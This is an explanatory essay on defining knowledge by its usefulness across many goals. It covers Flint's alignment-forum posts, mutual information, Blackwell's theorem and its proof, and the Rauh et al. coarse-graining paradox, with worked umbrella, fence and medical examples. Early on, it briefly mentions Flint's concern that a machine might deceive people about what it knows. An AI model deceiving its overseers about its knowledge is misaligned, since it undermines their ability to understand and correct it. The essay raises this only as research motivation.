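# Defining relevant knowledge by its usefulness across many goals

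## The problem of defining knowledge without knowing the goal

One way to define knowledge is as information that would help an agent with a wide range of the goals it might have. Economists and decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing how well a person can choose with it and without it, but they usually start with a known goal. If a farmer wants a good harvest, a rain forecast is useful to her and the colour of her neighbour's fence is not. If we don't know her goal, it is much less clear what makes the forecast more valuable than the colour of the fence.

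In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex Flint asked what knowledge is when no goal is given. If someone points at a region inside a closed physical system and claims that knowledge is accumulating there, what physical fact makes the claim true?

He asked because he wanted to be able to tell whether, say, a robot vacuum cleaner had worked out a theory of human psychology from watching its owners. He wanted to tell this from the machine's internals, because a machine that deceives people may also deceive them about what it knows. He therefore couldn't define knowledge by a machine's answers to questions. He also wanted a definition in physical terms that didn't take words such as "agent" or "computer" as basic. The definition had to imply that anything which steers the future towards a goal accumulates knowledge.

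The posts rely mainly on a few examples. One is an ordinary rock. Another is a recorder, which only stores raw sensor data; in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint imagines a video camera that has been recording the cosmos since the universe began. A third is a sailing ship whose crew is mapping a coastline. Most people would say that the map is knowledge and that the rock has none. The recorder is harder to classify because it seems to have some knowledge, but less than its enormous store of data would suggest.

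### Why counting bits fails

The obvious candidate for a physical definition of knowledge is mutual information, the average number of bits by which looking at one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. If identifying the state of a region's surroundings takes twenty such questions on average, but only fifteen after looking at the region, then the region and its surroundings share five bits.

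Flint tried this on a computer inside a shipping container. The computer scans the container with a camera, finds a certain object and stores its location in memory. Over many runs with the object in different places, the contents of the memory vary with the object's position. An observer could measure this connection without knowing how the computer encodes positions, or even that it is a computer. This is an advantage, because a definition that required a map to visibly resemble its territory would exclude a map stored as ones and zeros.

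But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case. Each photon can excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these changes build up into a record of where the object was. The case may end up sharing as much information with the object's position as the memory does. By the same argument, a rock orbiting the Earth gathers an immense amount of information about human affairs. The measure also fails for self-knowledge. A computer that examines its own processor under an electron microscope is surely learning something, but the measure does not show an increase. Any object, even a rock, always has the maximum possible mutual information with itself, which equals its entropy (roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its exact state).

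The orbiting rock example is open to an objection. Suppose A and B are random bits and C records only whether they differ. Someone who knows nothing about B learns nothing about A from C, although B and C together determine A. The imprint on a rock likewise depends on everything else that struck it. If all of that is unknown, the rock may share far less information with human affairs than the photon story suggests. This somewhat weakens the example, but the objection doesn't apply to the recorder, whose data are clean.

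Flint's own way of excluding the rock was to count only information that appears at the level of certain groups of physical states. In a working computer, for example, an engineer can sort the countless arrangements of electrons in a memory cell into two groups, "high" and "low", and predict the machine's next step from the groups alone. This rule excludes stray marks on a rock but not the recorder, which scores at least as high as a machine that builds a model of its surroundings from the same footage. Turning footage into a model adds no observations, so it cannot raise the mutual information, and it usually discards detail. The step that people would most naturally call coming to understand something therefore adds nothing to the score or lowers it.

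A commenter on Flint's first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), was content to say that a rock, examined as a quantum object, knows about human affairs. Flint replied that he was looking for something narrower, information that is also ready for use in action. He would be a little concerned if a vacuum cleaner stored video of its owners, and much more concerned if it had a working model of their minds, even though somebody could build that model from the video.

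The ship example shows that requiring actual use is too strict. Suppose the ship sinks and nobody ever acts on the map. Flint had also tried defining knowledge by the effective action it leads to, and he counted this case against that definition, because anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map taking shape. So the definition has to depend on what the information could do for somebody, which leaves open who that is and what their goal is. Another commenter doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a tidy definition, since a fact's importance varies so much with the goal. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but he still wanted an objective difference between a rock from outer space and an alien artefact whose inscriptions any intelligent species could decode.

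### Models that are good for many goals

A question that Eigil Rischel posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, suggests where such a difference might lie. On 2 February 2021, a few months before Flint's series, he asked whether anybody had used quantification over utility functions to define how good a model is. A utility function assigns a number to each result, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers. Quantifying over utility functions means making a claim about all or most of them, rather than about one particular agent's.

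Rischel considered a simple game in which an agent sees a randomly chosen situation and picks an action, and the result depends partly on something hidden. To choose sensibly, the agent needs a model, which is a set of probabilities for the results of each action in each situation. Rischel contrasted two ways a model can be good. Its probabilities can match the true ones, or it can lead to good results, meaning that an agent with a given utility function does well by taking the actions that are best according to the model.

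Judging a model by how well it matches the world doesn't require knowing the utility function. An agent can find an accurate model first and choose a goal later, or give the model to someone with other goals who faces the same game. This standard works less well for coarse models, which leave out distinctions. A group of results still has a true probability, but if a model groups two actions together, there may be no true probability of a result given that group, because the chance of getting wet "given that she takes an umbrella or a newspaper" depends on how often she takes each. Accuracy alone also gives no reason to keep one true detail over another.

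Rischel suggested using the second standard to get the advantage of the first. He took the idea from work that measures an action's impact by how much it changes the utility an agent could attain, combined across many utility functions. He proposed judging a model by how well agents who rely on it would act under "all", "most" or "a wide range" of utility functions.

Those phrases set different requirements. With "all", nobody has to weigh one goal against another, but if two models each do better on some goals, neither counts as better overall. "Most" requires a way of measuring sets of utility functions, because there are infinitely many utility functions. "A wide range" requires someone to choose which goals to include, and a careless choice will make the definition depend on the goal again, which it was meant to avoid.

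The builders of a model that predicts illness from clinical records often do not know exactly how doctors will use it. This is a smaller version of the same problem, because a model has far fewer possible clinical uses than there are goals that anyone could have. *Deriving the expected utility of a predictive model when the utilities are uncertain* notes that many builders therefore use scores that do not refer to any decision, such as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The paper adds a score that measures how useful a model can be expected to be when the utilities themselves are uncertain, and uses it to compare two models for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

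### The weather and the fence

An example small enough to work out by hand makes the proposals easier to compare. A woman is about to leave her house. It is either raining or dry outside, and her neighbour has painted his fence either red or blue. A state is one complete way the part of the world under discussion could be, so there are four states: rain and red, rain and blue, dry and red, dry and blue. She considers all four equally likely.

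A signal is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. Four signals will matter:

- the weather signal, which tells her whether it is raining;
- the colour signal, which tells her the colour of the fence;
- the parity signal, which tells her only whether the pair is "rain and red or dry and blue", or one of the other two;
- the signal for everything, which tells her the exact state.

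All four signals are noiseless, so each one partitions the states, grouping together those that produce the same value. A signal can also be noisy, such as a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather.

The woman's posterior is the set of probabilities she gives the states after seeing a signal. If the colour signal shows red, the two states with a red fence each have probability 0.5 and the other two have zero, but her probability of rain does not change. If the forecast is for rain, her probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

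A decision problem is a set of actions together with a utility for each action in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* illustrates this with rain and an umbrella, and the same example works here. The woman can take her umbrella or leave it. She gets a utility of 1 if she takes it when it rains or leaves it when it's dry, and 0 otherwise. The colour of the fence doesn't affect her utility.

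The value of a signal is the best expected utility she can attain with it, minus the best she can attain without it. Write ω for a state, s for what the signal shows, a for an action and u for utility. Then

value = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ Σ_ω P(ω | s) · u(a, ω) − maxₐ Σ_ω P(ω) · u(a, ω)

The first part is the average result if she takes the best action for each thing the signal might show. The second part is the best average result she can get using only her original probabilities. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore the signal.

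With no signal she is right half the time, so the second part is 0.5. With the weather signal she is always right, so its value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The colour signal leaves the chance of rain at one half, so its value is 0. Parity also has a value of 0, because if it shows the first pair, rain with a red fence and dry weather with a blue fence are equally likely.

In a comment on Flint's post about action, John Wentworth pictured a medieval smith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If the smith cannot tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them alike, so missing information limits his plans. The numbers above are easy to check in the same way, by counting the woman's plans. Without a signal, she has two, always taking the umbrella and never taking it. Knowing the parity gives her two more, since she can now act differently on the two groups, but each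 of the four plans is right in only two of the four states. Knowing the weather also gives her four plans, and one of them is right in every state.

The mutual information between a signal and the state is the uncertainty about the state before the signal minus the average uncertainty after it, measured in bits. With four equally likely states, the uncertainty starts at two bits. Any of the first three signals narrows the four states to two, which leaves one bit of uncertainty.

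| Signal | Mutual information with the state | Value in the umbrella problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Colour | 1 bit | 0 |
| Parity | 1 bit | 0 |
| Everything | 2 bits | 0.5 |

The number of bits a piece of information carries is a poor guide to its value. The noisy forecast carries only about 0.28 bits, much less than the fence's colour, but its value to the woman is 0.3 because following it makes her right 80% of the time. Counting only bits about the weather would fix the measure, since colour and parity would both score zero. But this fix requires someone to have already decided that the weather is what matters, which means they have already chosen the goal.

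These definitions concern the information that a signal carries about the state, and whether that information is worth having. They leave aside the conditions that philosophers usually attach to knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, and many have written about what else it requires. For example, a thirsty traveller who follows a mirage and finds water under a rock at that spot had a true belief, but only by luck.

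### Two tests for a definition

Flint's objects and the fence give two tests that any proposal should pass. One is whether it ranks the ship's map above the recorder. Value, as defined above, does not obviously do so. If the crew could have drawn the map from a recording of the coast, then someone with the recording and unlimited time could draw it too, and could make every decision that the map supports. The formula does not include the work of drawing it. Likewise, in the table, the signal for everything is always worth at least as much as the weather signal. Considering more decision problems does not fix this by itself. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes the Blackwell order, in which one signal ranks above another if it leaves such an agent better off whatever the decision problem, and a complete recording does very well by that standard.

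The other test is whether a proposal calls the fence's colour irrelevant to someone who only wants to stay dry. This is easy for the umbrella problem alone, since learning the colour by itself is worth zero. The test has to consider colour by itself because, if the woman already has the parity signal, the colour tells her whether it is raining and is worth 0.5. The test is harder to pass when the definition must also allow for other goals, as a goal-free definition must. Someone who wants to buy matching paint needs to know the colour and does not care about the rain. If his utility function counts as much as hers, the fence's colour is as good a candidate for knowledge as the weather.

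## Blackwell's theorem: better information for every decision-maker

The paint buyer and the woman with the umbrella disagree about whether the weather or the fence is more worth looking at, but they have to rank some pairs of signals the same way. For example, nobody has a reason to prefer a forecast that is right 80% of the time to looking out of the window. Anyone who can see the weather can make an equally good forecast by writing down what they see and reversing it one time in five.

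The home-made forecast is a garbling of the view from the window. A garbling is a signal that someone could make from another signal by fixed or random processing, without looking at the state again. A garbling clearly can't be better than the original. The statistician David Blackwell's theorem adds that one signal is at least as good as another for everybody only if the other is a garbling of it. So if a signal is not a garbling of its rival, it is better than the rival for at least one goal.

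The idea of comparing signals across all decisions came from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a signal is at least as informative as its garblings. He could prove the converse only for two states, and did not know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein proved it for signals with finitely many possible values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited them, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

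### Three conditions that stand or fall together

The two signals are S and T, and the values a signal can show are its readings. In state ω, S shows reading s with probability P(s | ω), and T shows reading t with probability P(t | ω). There are finitely many states, readings and actions.

A plan for using S gives a probability α(a | s) of taking each action a after each reading s. The plan and the signal together determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each state:

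d(a | ω) = Σₛ α(a | s) · P(s | ω)

We can call this table of probabilities her behaviour. With the view from the window, the woman can take her umbrella every time it rains and never when it is dry. She cannot achieve that behaviour with the forecast. If she follows the forecast, she takes the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones.

According to the theorem, if any one of these conditions holds, so do the other two:

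- T is a garbling of S. That is, some rule g gives each reading t a probability g(t | s) that depends only on s, and P(t | ω) = Σₛ g(t | s) · P(s | ω) for every t and ω.
- S allows every behaviour that T allows, whatever the set of actions.
- S is at least as valuable as T in every decision problem.

When they hold, S stands above T in the Blackwell order, where "above" includes ties. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, compares a signal that is right three times in four with two independent readings of the same signal. The single reading is a garbling of the pair, because anyone who has the pair can ignore one. But the pair is worth no more than the single reading for guessing which of two equally likely states holds. If the readings agree, the agent makes the same guess she would have made from one, and if they conflict, the two states are equally likely again.

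The extra reading becomes useful when mistakes are heavily penalized. Suppose a right guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 5, and the agent may decline to guess. With one reading she should decline, since guessing earns 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5 on average. Two readings agree five times in eight, and are then right 90% of the time. Guessing when they agree earns 0.4 on average, and she declines when they disagree, so the pair is worth 0.25 overall.

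### The proof

Suppose that T is a garbling of S and that someone has a plan β for acting on T. If she has S instead, she can apply the rule g to what she sees and then act on the result as β prescribes. Her plan for S is α(a | s) = Σₜ β(a | t) · g(t | s), and it produces the same behaviour:

Σₛ α(a | s) · P(s | ω) = Σₜ β(a | t) · Σₛ g(t | s) · P(s | ω) = Σₜ β(a | t) · P(t | ω)

So S allows every behaviour that T allows. For the converse, suppose S allows every behaviour that T allows, and let the actions be announcements, one for each reading of T. Someone with T can announce its reading, so that in state ω she announces t with probability P(t | ω). By assumption, someone with S can follow a plan that produces each announcement with the same probabilities, and that plan is the garbling rule g.

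Expected utility is Σ_ω P(ω) · Σₐ d(a | ω) · u(a, ω), so the signal affects it only through the behaviour d. If every behaviour possible with T is also possible with S, the best behaviour possible with S is at least as good as the best possible with T.

The hard step is to show that if S is at least as valuable as T for every utility function, then S allows every behaviour that T allows. It is easiest to prove the contrapositive. Suppose that T allows some behaviour d* that S does not. We then need to find a utility function for which T is more valuable than S.

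Each behaviour can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate for every pair of an action and a state, so two actions and four states give eight coordinates. Let D be the set of points that S allows. D is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, since an agent who could follow either of two plans could also choose between them by tossing a fair or biased coin. D is also bounded and contains its own edge, because a plan is a finite list of probabilities between 0 and 1 and each coordinate of the behaviour is a weighted sum of them.

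The point d* lies outside D. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that a flat surface fits between such a set and any point outside it. In symbols, there are numbers v(a, ω), one for each coordinate, such that

Σ v(a, ω) · d(a | ω) < Σ v(a, ω) · d*(a | ω) for every d in D,

where the sums run over all actions and states.

Since v gives a number to each action in each state, it is a utility function. If the n states are equally likely, dividing both sides by n turns them into expected utilities. An agent whose utility is v therefore does better with d*, which T allows, than with anything S allows. Her best result without any signal is the same in both cases, so T is more valuable to her than S. So if S is at least as valuable as T in every decision problem, no such d* exists.

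The states don't have to be equally likely. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that rescaling the utilities compensates for a change in the original probabilities. If a state becomes half as likely, doubling all the utilities in that state leaves every comparison unchanged. People with different expectations therefore agree about the order, provided none of them rules out any state.

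In this argument, v is whatever list of numbers describes the separating surface, so it need not be a sensible goal. The theorem needs all such lists to count as goals. If only some utility functions count, S could be at least as good as T for all of them even though T is not a garbling of S. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) works out which other rankings of information can still be described equivalently in terms of value or noise.

 

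Each decision problem can be described by a function that gives the best expected utility for each posterior. The main result of *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) is that a ranking has both descriptions exactly when it comes from a collection of functions that is closed under maxima, meaning that for any two functions in the collection, the function that equals the larger of them at each posterior is also in the collection.

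Another proof shows more clearly why one garbling rule is enough. If S is at least as valuable as T in every decision problem, then for each utility function some rule for processing S does as well as T, but the rule may differ between utility functions. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, uses a two-player game to show that a single rule works for all of them. One player chooses a rule for processing S. Her opponent chooses losses between 0 and 1 for responding to each reading of T in each state, and tries to make the processed signal lose more than T does. For any particular choice of losses, the first player has a rule that loses no more than T. Because the game has an equilibrium, she also has a single rule that loses no more than T for every choice of losses.

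If this rule made some reading more likely in some state than T does, her opponent could win by attaching a loss only to that reading in that state. So the rule makes no reading more likely than T does in any state. Since the probabilities in each state add up to one, the processed signal must match T exactly.

### Choosing what to measure

The order is useful to someone who has to choose a measurement before knowing what will depend on it. Blackwell applied it to two characteristics in a population. For illustration, suppose that 5% of people have an illness and 30% smoke. Either 1.5% of people both smoke and have the illness, as expected if the two are unrelated, or 3% do. A researcher can sample from the ill, the healthy, the smokers or the non-smokers, and check each person for the other characteristic.

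Blackwell showed that sampling from the rarest group is the most informative choice, whatever decision follows. In this example the rarest group is the ill, of whom 30% smoke if there is no link and 60% if there is. Among smokers, 5% would be ill without a link and 10% with one, so finding a healthy smoker is only weak evidence about whether there is a link. For any sample size, sampling only the ill is at least as good as sampling a mixture of the groups.

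### A signal with more bits that loses

Most pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. Take two equally likely states, rain and dry. Signal A always names one of them and is wrong 10% of the time. Signal B reveals the true state 60% of the time and is otherwise blank.

The mutual information between signal A and the state is 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For signal B it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits. Both formulas are from *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (Kougang-Yombi and Hązła, 2024).

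If the agent has to guess the state, she is right 90% of the time with A. With B she is right whenever it reveals the state and half the time when it is blank, so she is right 80% of the time overall. Now suppose a right guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 10 and abstaining earns 0. Guessing with A would earn 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, so she abstains and gets 0. With B she guesses only when it reveals the state, and gets 0.6 on average.

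| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the state | 0.531 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Share of right guesses when she must guess | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average result when errors cost 10 and she may abstain | 0 | 0.6 |

Neither signal ranks above the other in Blackwell's order, and the one with more bits does worse on the plain guessing task. When abstaining is allowed, A is better if the penalty for an error is below 3 and B is better if it is above 3. At exactly 3, both yield 0.6.

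In the guessing task, the separating surface from the proof is a line. Let x be the chance that the agent says "rain" when it rains, and y the chance that she says "dry" when it is dry. With B, x + y can't exceed 1.6, because on blank readings, raising x lowers y by the same amount. With A, she can reach x = y = 0.9, a sum of 1.8. The line x + y = 1.7 separates this point from every point she can reach with B. Its coefficients give a utility of 1 for each right guess, which is the goal for which A is better.

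Changing the original probabilities of rain and dry would not make the bit count a reliable guide to which signal is better for every decision-maker. *Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components*, a 2015 paper on communication, gives exact thresholds for signals of these two types.

For an error rate of 10%, *Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components* implies that B carries at least as many bits as A under every set of original probabilities if B is blank no more than 46.9% of the time. But A is a garbling of B only if B is blank no more than 20% of the time, because someone who has to turn blanks into forecasts will get half of them wrong, and half of 20% is A's error rate. B is blank 40% of the time, so it carries at least as many bits as A under any original probabilities, but A is not a garbling of B.

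Even the advantage in bits depends on which fact the bits are about. Suppose the agent cares about something that agrees with the weather only 60% of the time, such as whether a friend will stay at home. A then carries roughly 0.0185 bits about that, and B roughly 0.0174.

### Comparing signals by their posteriors

Comparing posteriors is often an easier way to check whether one signal stands above another. In Liang's example, one reading leaves the probability of a state at 0.25 or 0.75, while two readings leave it at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The 0.25 is an average of 0.1 and 0.5, with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, and the 0.75 is an average of 0.9 and 0.5 with the same weights. In general, S stands above T exactly when you can get S's posteriors by spreading out T's in this way, without changing their averages.

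*Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives a simple version of this test for signals with as many readings as there are states. If such a signal's posteriors are not degenerate (with three states, they must form a proper triangle), it stands above exactly those signals whose posteriors all lie within the shape its own posteriors form. Suppose there are two states, rain and no rain. Signal A has two readings, which give posteriors for rain of 0.1 and 0.9, and signal B's posteriors for rain are 0, 0.5 and 1. A does not stand above B, because 0 and 1 lie outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

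Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a test for two states that works with any number of readings, and we can picture it as a bet. Suppose the agent can sell, at a price c, a ticket that pays the buyer 1 if it rains. She sells if her probability of rain is below c, and her expected gain is the difference. S ranks above T exactly when her expected earnings with S are at least as high as with T at every price. At a price of 0.5, she expects to earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 with B. At a price of 0.1, she earns nothing with A and expects to earn 0.03 with B. A is better at the first price and B at the second, so the order does not rank them.

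With three or more states, agreement is even more fragile. Blackwell gave an example that amounts to comparing two lamps. The first lights with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of three states holds, and the second with probability 0.49, 0.5 or 0.52. The second lamp is not a garbling of the first, even though, if the states are equally likely, the first carries about 0.67 bits and the second less than 0.001. Any lamp made from the first must light in the middle state with a probability exactly halfway between its probabilities in the other two, and 0.5 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52.

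The theorem therefore implies that somebody must prefer the poor lamp. One example is a person offered a bet that pays 1 in either outer state and loses 2 in the middle one. The good lamp is worthless to her because the bet has an expected value of exactly zero whether that lamp is on or off. If she bets only when the poor lamp lights, she earns (0.49 − 1 + 0.52) / 3, or about 0.003, on average. The gain is tiny and the bet is contrived, but this is enough to prevent the good lamp from ranking above the poor one.

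### Finer and coarser divisions

The order is simpler for noiseless signals, each of which partitions the states into groups. One noiseless signal ranks above another exactly when its partition refines the other's, meaning that each group in the first partition lies inside a single group of the second.

If S refines T, anyone who knows which group of S contains the true state can look up which group of T contains it, so T is a garbling of S. If S does not refine T, there are two states that are in the same group of S but in different groups of T. Consider an agent with two actions, one that earns 1 in the first of these states and one that earns 1 in the second, with 0 in all other cases. She can take the right action in either state if she has T, but must act the same way in both if she has S, so T is worth more to her. This argument doesn't need a hyperplane, because the two states give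 the utility function directly.

In the fence example, weather, colour and parity each divide the four states into two pairs in a different way. None of these partitions refines another, so the order doesn't rank the three signals against one another. Only the full signal, which puts each state in its own group, ranks above all three.

The four states allow 15 partitions, which form 105 pairs. The order ranks 45 of these pairs, 27 of which include either the full signal or the signal that reveals nothing. *Natural Abstraction*, a post on when agents with different goals would keep the same information, contains the general conclusions.

 

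If two different partitions have the same number of groups, neither ranks above the other, as *Natural Abstraction* points out, and only the full division ranks above every other partition. A signal with only two possible readings therefore has no single use that is best for every goal. No signal can rank above the colour of the fence unless it also reveals that colour.

Noiseless signals combine neatly. Learning any two of the weather, the colour and the parity is the same as learning everything. Any two partitions have a coarsest common refinement, which corresponds to seeing both signals. This does not always hold when noisy signals are included. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that with more than two states, the signals ranked above two given signals need not include a lowest one, and those ranked below both need not include a highest one. The order therefore gives no general definition of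 the information two noisy signals share.

### What "knows at least as much" means here

When S stands above T, Bertschinger and Rauh say that S "knows everything that" T knows about the state. This sense of "knows at least as much" doesn't depend on anyone's goal, and it was part of what Flint wanted. But it compares how useful each signal is on its own, so someone who already has S may still gain from T.

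Suppose one weather station is right 80% of the time and another, which errs independently, is right 70% of the time. The worse station is a garbling of the better one in Blackwell's sense, because reversing one in six of the better station's forecasts at random would imitate it. Now take an agent who earns 1 for a right guess, loses 5 for a wrong one and may abstain. With the better station alone, she should abstain. With both, she can guess when they agree and earn 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 on average.

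The order also doesn't measure how much better one signal is than another. It ranks the view from the window above the 80% forecast, but the gap between them depends on the stakes. In the umbrella problem the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and for someone with ten times as much at stake it is 2. The order ignores the work of processing a signal too, so a scrambled copy of a recording ranks equal to the original if anyone could in principle unscramble it.

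The order also has no notion of relevance. If the fence's colour were irrelevant, adding it to the weather signal would leave that signal's rank unchanged. But adding it raises the rank, because weather and colour together are the full signal, which the paint buyer strictly prefers to the weather alone. If the only states were rain and dry, the colour would be pure noise, and adding it would not change the signal's value to anyone. The theorem compares signals about a given list of states, so whoever leaves colour out of those states has already decided that it doesn't matter. Börgers makes this assumption explicit in his notes by describing the states as "payoff-relevant".

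## The coarse-graining paper and the objection that all information is useful to someone

Processing a signal after seeing it never makes it more valuable, but changing what goes into the signal can. Coarse-graining means treating several states as one, which destroys information. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) were therefore surprised to find an example in which coarse-graining the thing being measured makes the measurement more useful to somebody.

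Flint read the paper after someone mentioned it to him in a conversation about accumulating knowledge. In his review, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Information Theory* page lists as *The Blackwell order as a formalization of knowledge*, he says he suspected that knowledge comes from keeping the information that is most useful for as many different goals as possible and discarding the rest. To make this precise, he needed exact definitions of "useful" and of a wide range of goals, and Blackwell's order supplies both.

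### A test that improves when someone blurs it

The paper's example has three states, which a medical case can illustrate. A patient has no infection, a bacterial infection or a viral infection, and the doctor can give either an antibiotic or an antiviral. She scores 1 if the drug matches the infection and 0 otherwise, so if the patient has no infection, she scores 0 whatever she does.

She can use one of two tests. The direct test is an ordinary test run on the patient. For the merged test, an assistant finds out whether the patient has the virus. If not, the assistant picks someone at random from all the patients without the virus and runs the direct test on that person instead. Half of the patients without the virus are healthy, so the merged test averages the direct test's results for the first two states.

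| | No infection | Bacterial | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a positive direct test | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance of a positive merged test | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose the doctor gives the antiviral after a positive result and the antibiotic after a negative one. With the merged test, she gives the right drug to every patient with the virus and to two thirds of those with a bacterial infection, which earns her 1/4 + 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/2 on average. With the direct test, she gives the right drug to only one third of the bacterial patients and earns 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/8 = 3/8. No other way to use the direct test earns more, and she could earn the same 3/8 without a test by always giving the antibiotic. The direct test is therefore worth nothing to her, and the merged test is worth 1/8.

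The direct test doesn't help her much because it is usually positive for both infections, and she needs to tell them apart. Merging moves some positive results from bacterial patients to healthy ones, and for healthy patients the choice of drug doesn't matter.

Other people would prefer the direct test. Someone who only has to say whether the patient is healthy is right 7/8 of the time with the direct test. With the merged test she is right 5/8 of the time, the same as if she always answered "ill". Neither test ranks above the other in Blackwell's order.

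The direct test does carry more bits. The doctor starts with about 1.561 bits of uncertainty about the patient's condition. The direct test leaves 0.906 bits on average and the merged test leaves 1.25, so their mutual information with the state is 0.656 and 0.311 bits. (For the uncertainty after a negative direct test, Rauh and colleagues print 0.415 bits, but their own table of probabilities gives 0.811.)

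The effect also occurs when the direct signal is noiseless. In another of the paper's examples, three states are equally likely, and the direct signal separates the first from the other two. An agent can act or do nothing. Acting earns 1 in the second state, loses 1 in the third and makes no difference in the first. The direct signal is worthless to her because acting earns 0 on average whether the signal indicates the first state or the other two. Merging the first two states gives a signal that reads 0 half the time in each of them and never in the third. When she sees a 0, she can act safely and earns 1/2 on average. This happens a third of the time, so the merged signal is worth 1/6.

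### More bits under every set of probabilities

Rauh and colleagues also use a ranking from communication theory, in which one signal is "more capable" than another if it has at least as much mutual information with the state, whatever the original probabilities of the states. A signal is always more capable than its garblings, because processing a signal cannot add information about the state. But a signal can also be more capable than one that is not its garbling, as János Körner and Katalin Marton showed in 1975. For example, weather signal B from the previous section is more capable than signal A but does not rank above it in Blackwell's order.

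The paper states that a signal is always more capable than its merged version. In the doctor's example, the merged test depends on the patient only through whether he has the virus, so all of its bits about the patient are bits about the virus. The direct test carries just as many bits about the virus, because both tests are positive for everyone with it and for a third of the patients without it. The direct test also carries at least as many bits about the patient's condition as about the virus, since the condition settles whether he has the virus. It therefore carries at least as many bits about the condition as the merged test does.

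This works for the probabilities that went into the merged test. But the figure of one third assumes that half the patients without the virus are healthy. The definition of "more capable" requires holding both tests fixed while varying the probabilities, and the argument then fails. Suppose everyone has an infection, with a 0.6 chance that it is bacterial and a 0.4 chance that it is viral. The merged test then carries about 0.420 bits about the patient's condition and the direct test about 0.171. So the direct test is not more capable than the merged one, and the example doesn't support the paper's claim about this ranking. It still shows that a signal with more bits under the actual probabilities can be worse for somebody, and that merging states can produce the better signal.

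The same calculation explains the doctor's preference. Healthy patients never affect her result, and among the others, bacterial infections and viruses occur in a ratio of three to two, so their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The merged test carries fewer bits overall but more than twice as many about the question she has to answer.

### Whether the example is a paradox

Rauh and colleagues called the example paradoxical because the direct test seems at least as good for the doctor, yet she prefers the merged one. The merged test reveals information about a patient only through the virus, and the direct test is just as good for anything that depends only on the virus. The doctor can still prefer the merged test even when a little added noise makes it strictly less informative about the virus. They concluded that it is difficult to say formally what it means to "know more".

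A commenter on Flint's review answered that the two comparisons cover different goals. The claim that the direct test is as good about the virus covers only people whose results depend just on their action and on whether the patient has the virus. The doctor is not one of them, because the antibiotic earns her 1 if the patient has a bacterial infection and 0 if the patient is healthy.

This reply seems right. The intuitive argument assumes that giving the antibiotic to a patient without the virus is worth 1/2, because half of those patients are healthy. That holds for every result of the merged test, and correctly predicts that the doctor will earn 1/2 overall, but it fails for the direct test, where three quarters of the patients who test negative are healthy. The doctor's problem can only be rewritten as a problem about the virus if the test gives no further information about who is healthy.

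The commenter also doubted that the comparison has much to do with knowledge. The doctor can't turn the direct test into the merged one by thinking about its results. Merging changes how the world produces a result, so the paper compares the actual world with an altered one. If the test's results had depended only on the virus, merging would have changed nothing.

In the medical story, the alteration requires an assistant who already knows which patients have the virus. If the assistant told the doctor, she could give those patients the antiviral and everyone else the antibiotic, and would earn 5/8 on average, the most possible. Rauh and colleagues accept this. They say that the effect matters only when nobody can base the decision directly on the merged state, and they mention researchers who use a brain scan as a stand-in for neural activity, or GDP as a stand-in for prosperity. They warn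 that a decision can go better with the stand-in than with the thing it stands for, so good decisions don't show that the stand-in is a faithful substitute.

### What Flint took from the paper

Flint was more interested in what the paradox suggested about computation than in the paradox itself. He pointed out that information theory mostly leaves out deterministic computation, which can't create information. Once goals matter, rearranging information can be useful even if it adds none.

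Rauh and colleagues give a small example of this. Two states are equally likely, and the right action earns an agent 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A signal always reports the second state correctly but misreports the first 10% of the time, so the agent earns 1.4 on average. If she can swap the states before they reach the signal, the errors fall on the state where less is at stake, and she earns 1.45 with the same number of bits.

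Flint applied the idea to agents with limited memory, which have to choose what to keep. He thought they should put the more valuable information where it is most secure. This gives them a reason to turn footage into a model before storing it, whereas mutual information alone did not. But the reason comes from the limits on memory, which Blackwell's order leaves out.

His summary of the main example contains a mistake. He described one signal that ranks above another until states are merged in the same way before both, which can't happen. As Rauh and colleagues point out, if T is a garbling of S, the rule that turns S into T still works after any change to the states that feed both signals. Their example merges the states for only one of the two tests. Another commenter observed, and Flint agreed, that merging every state into one would make any two signals equally useless, but that would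 produce a tie rather than put the higher signal below the lower one.

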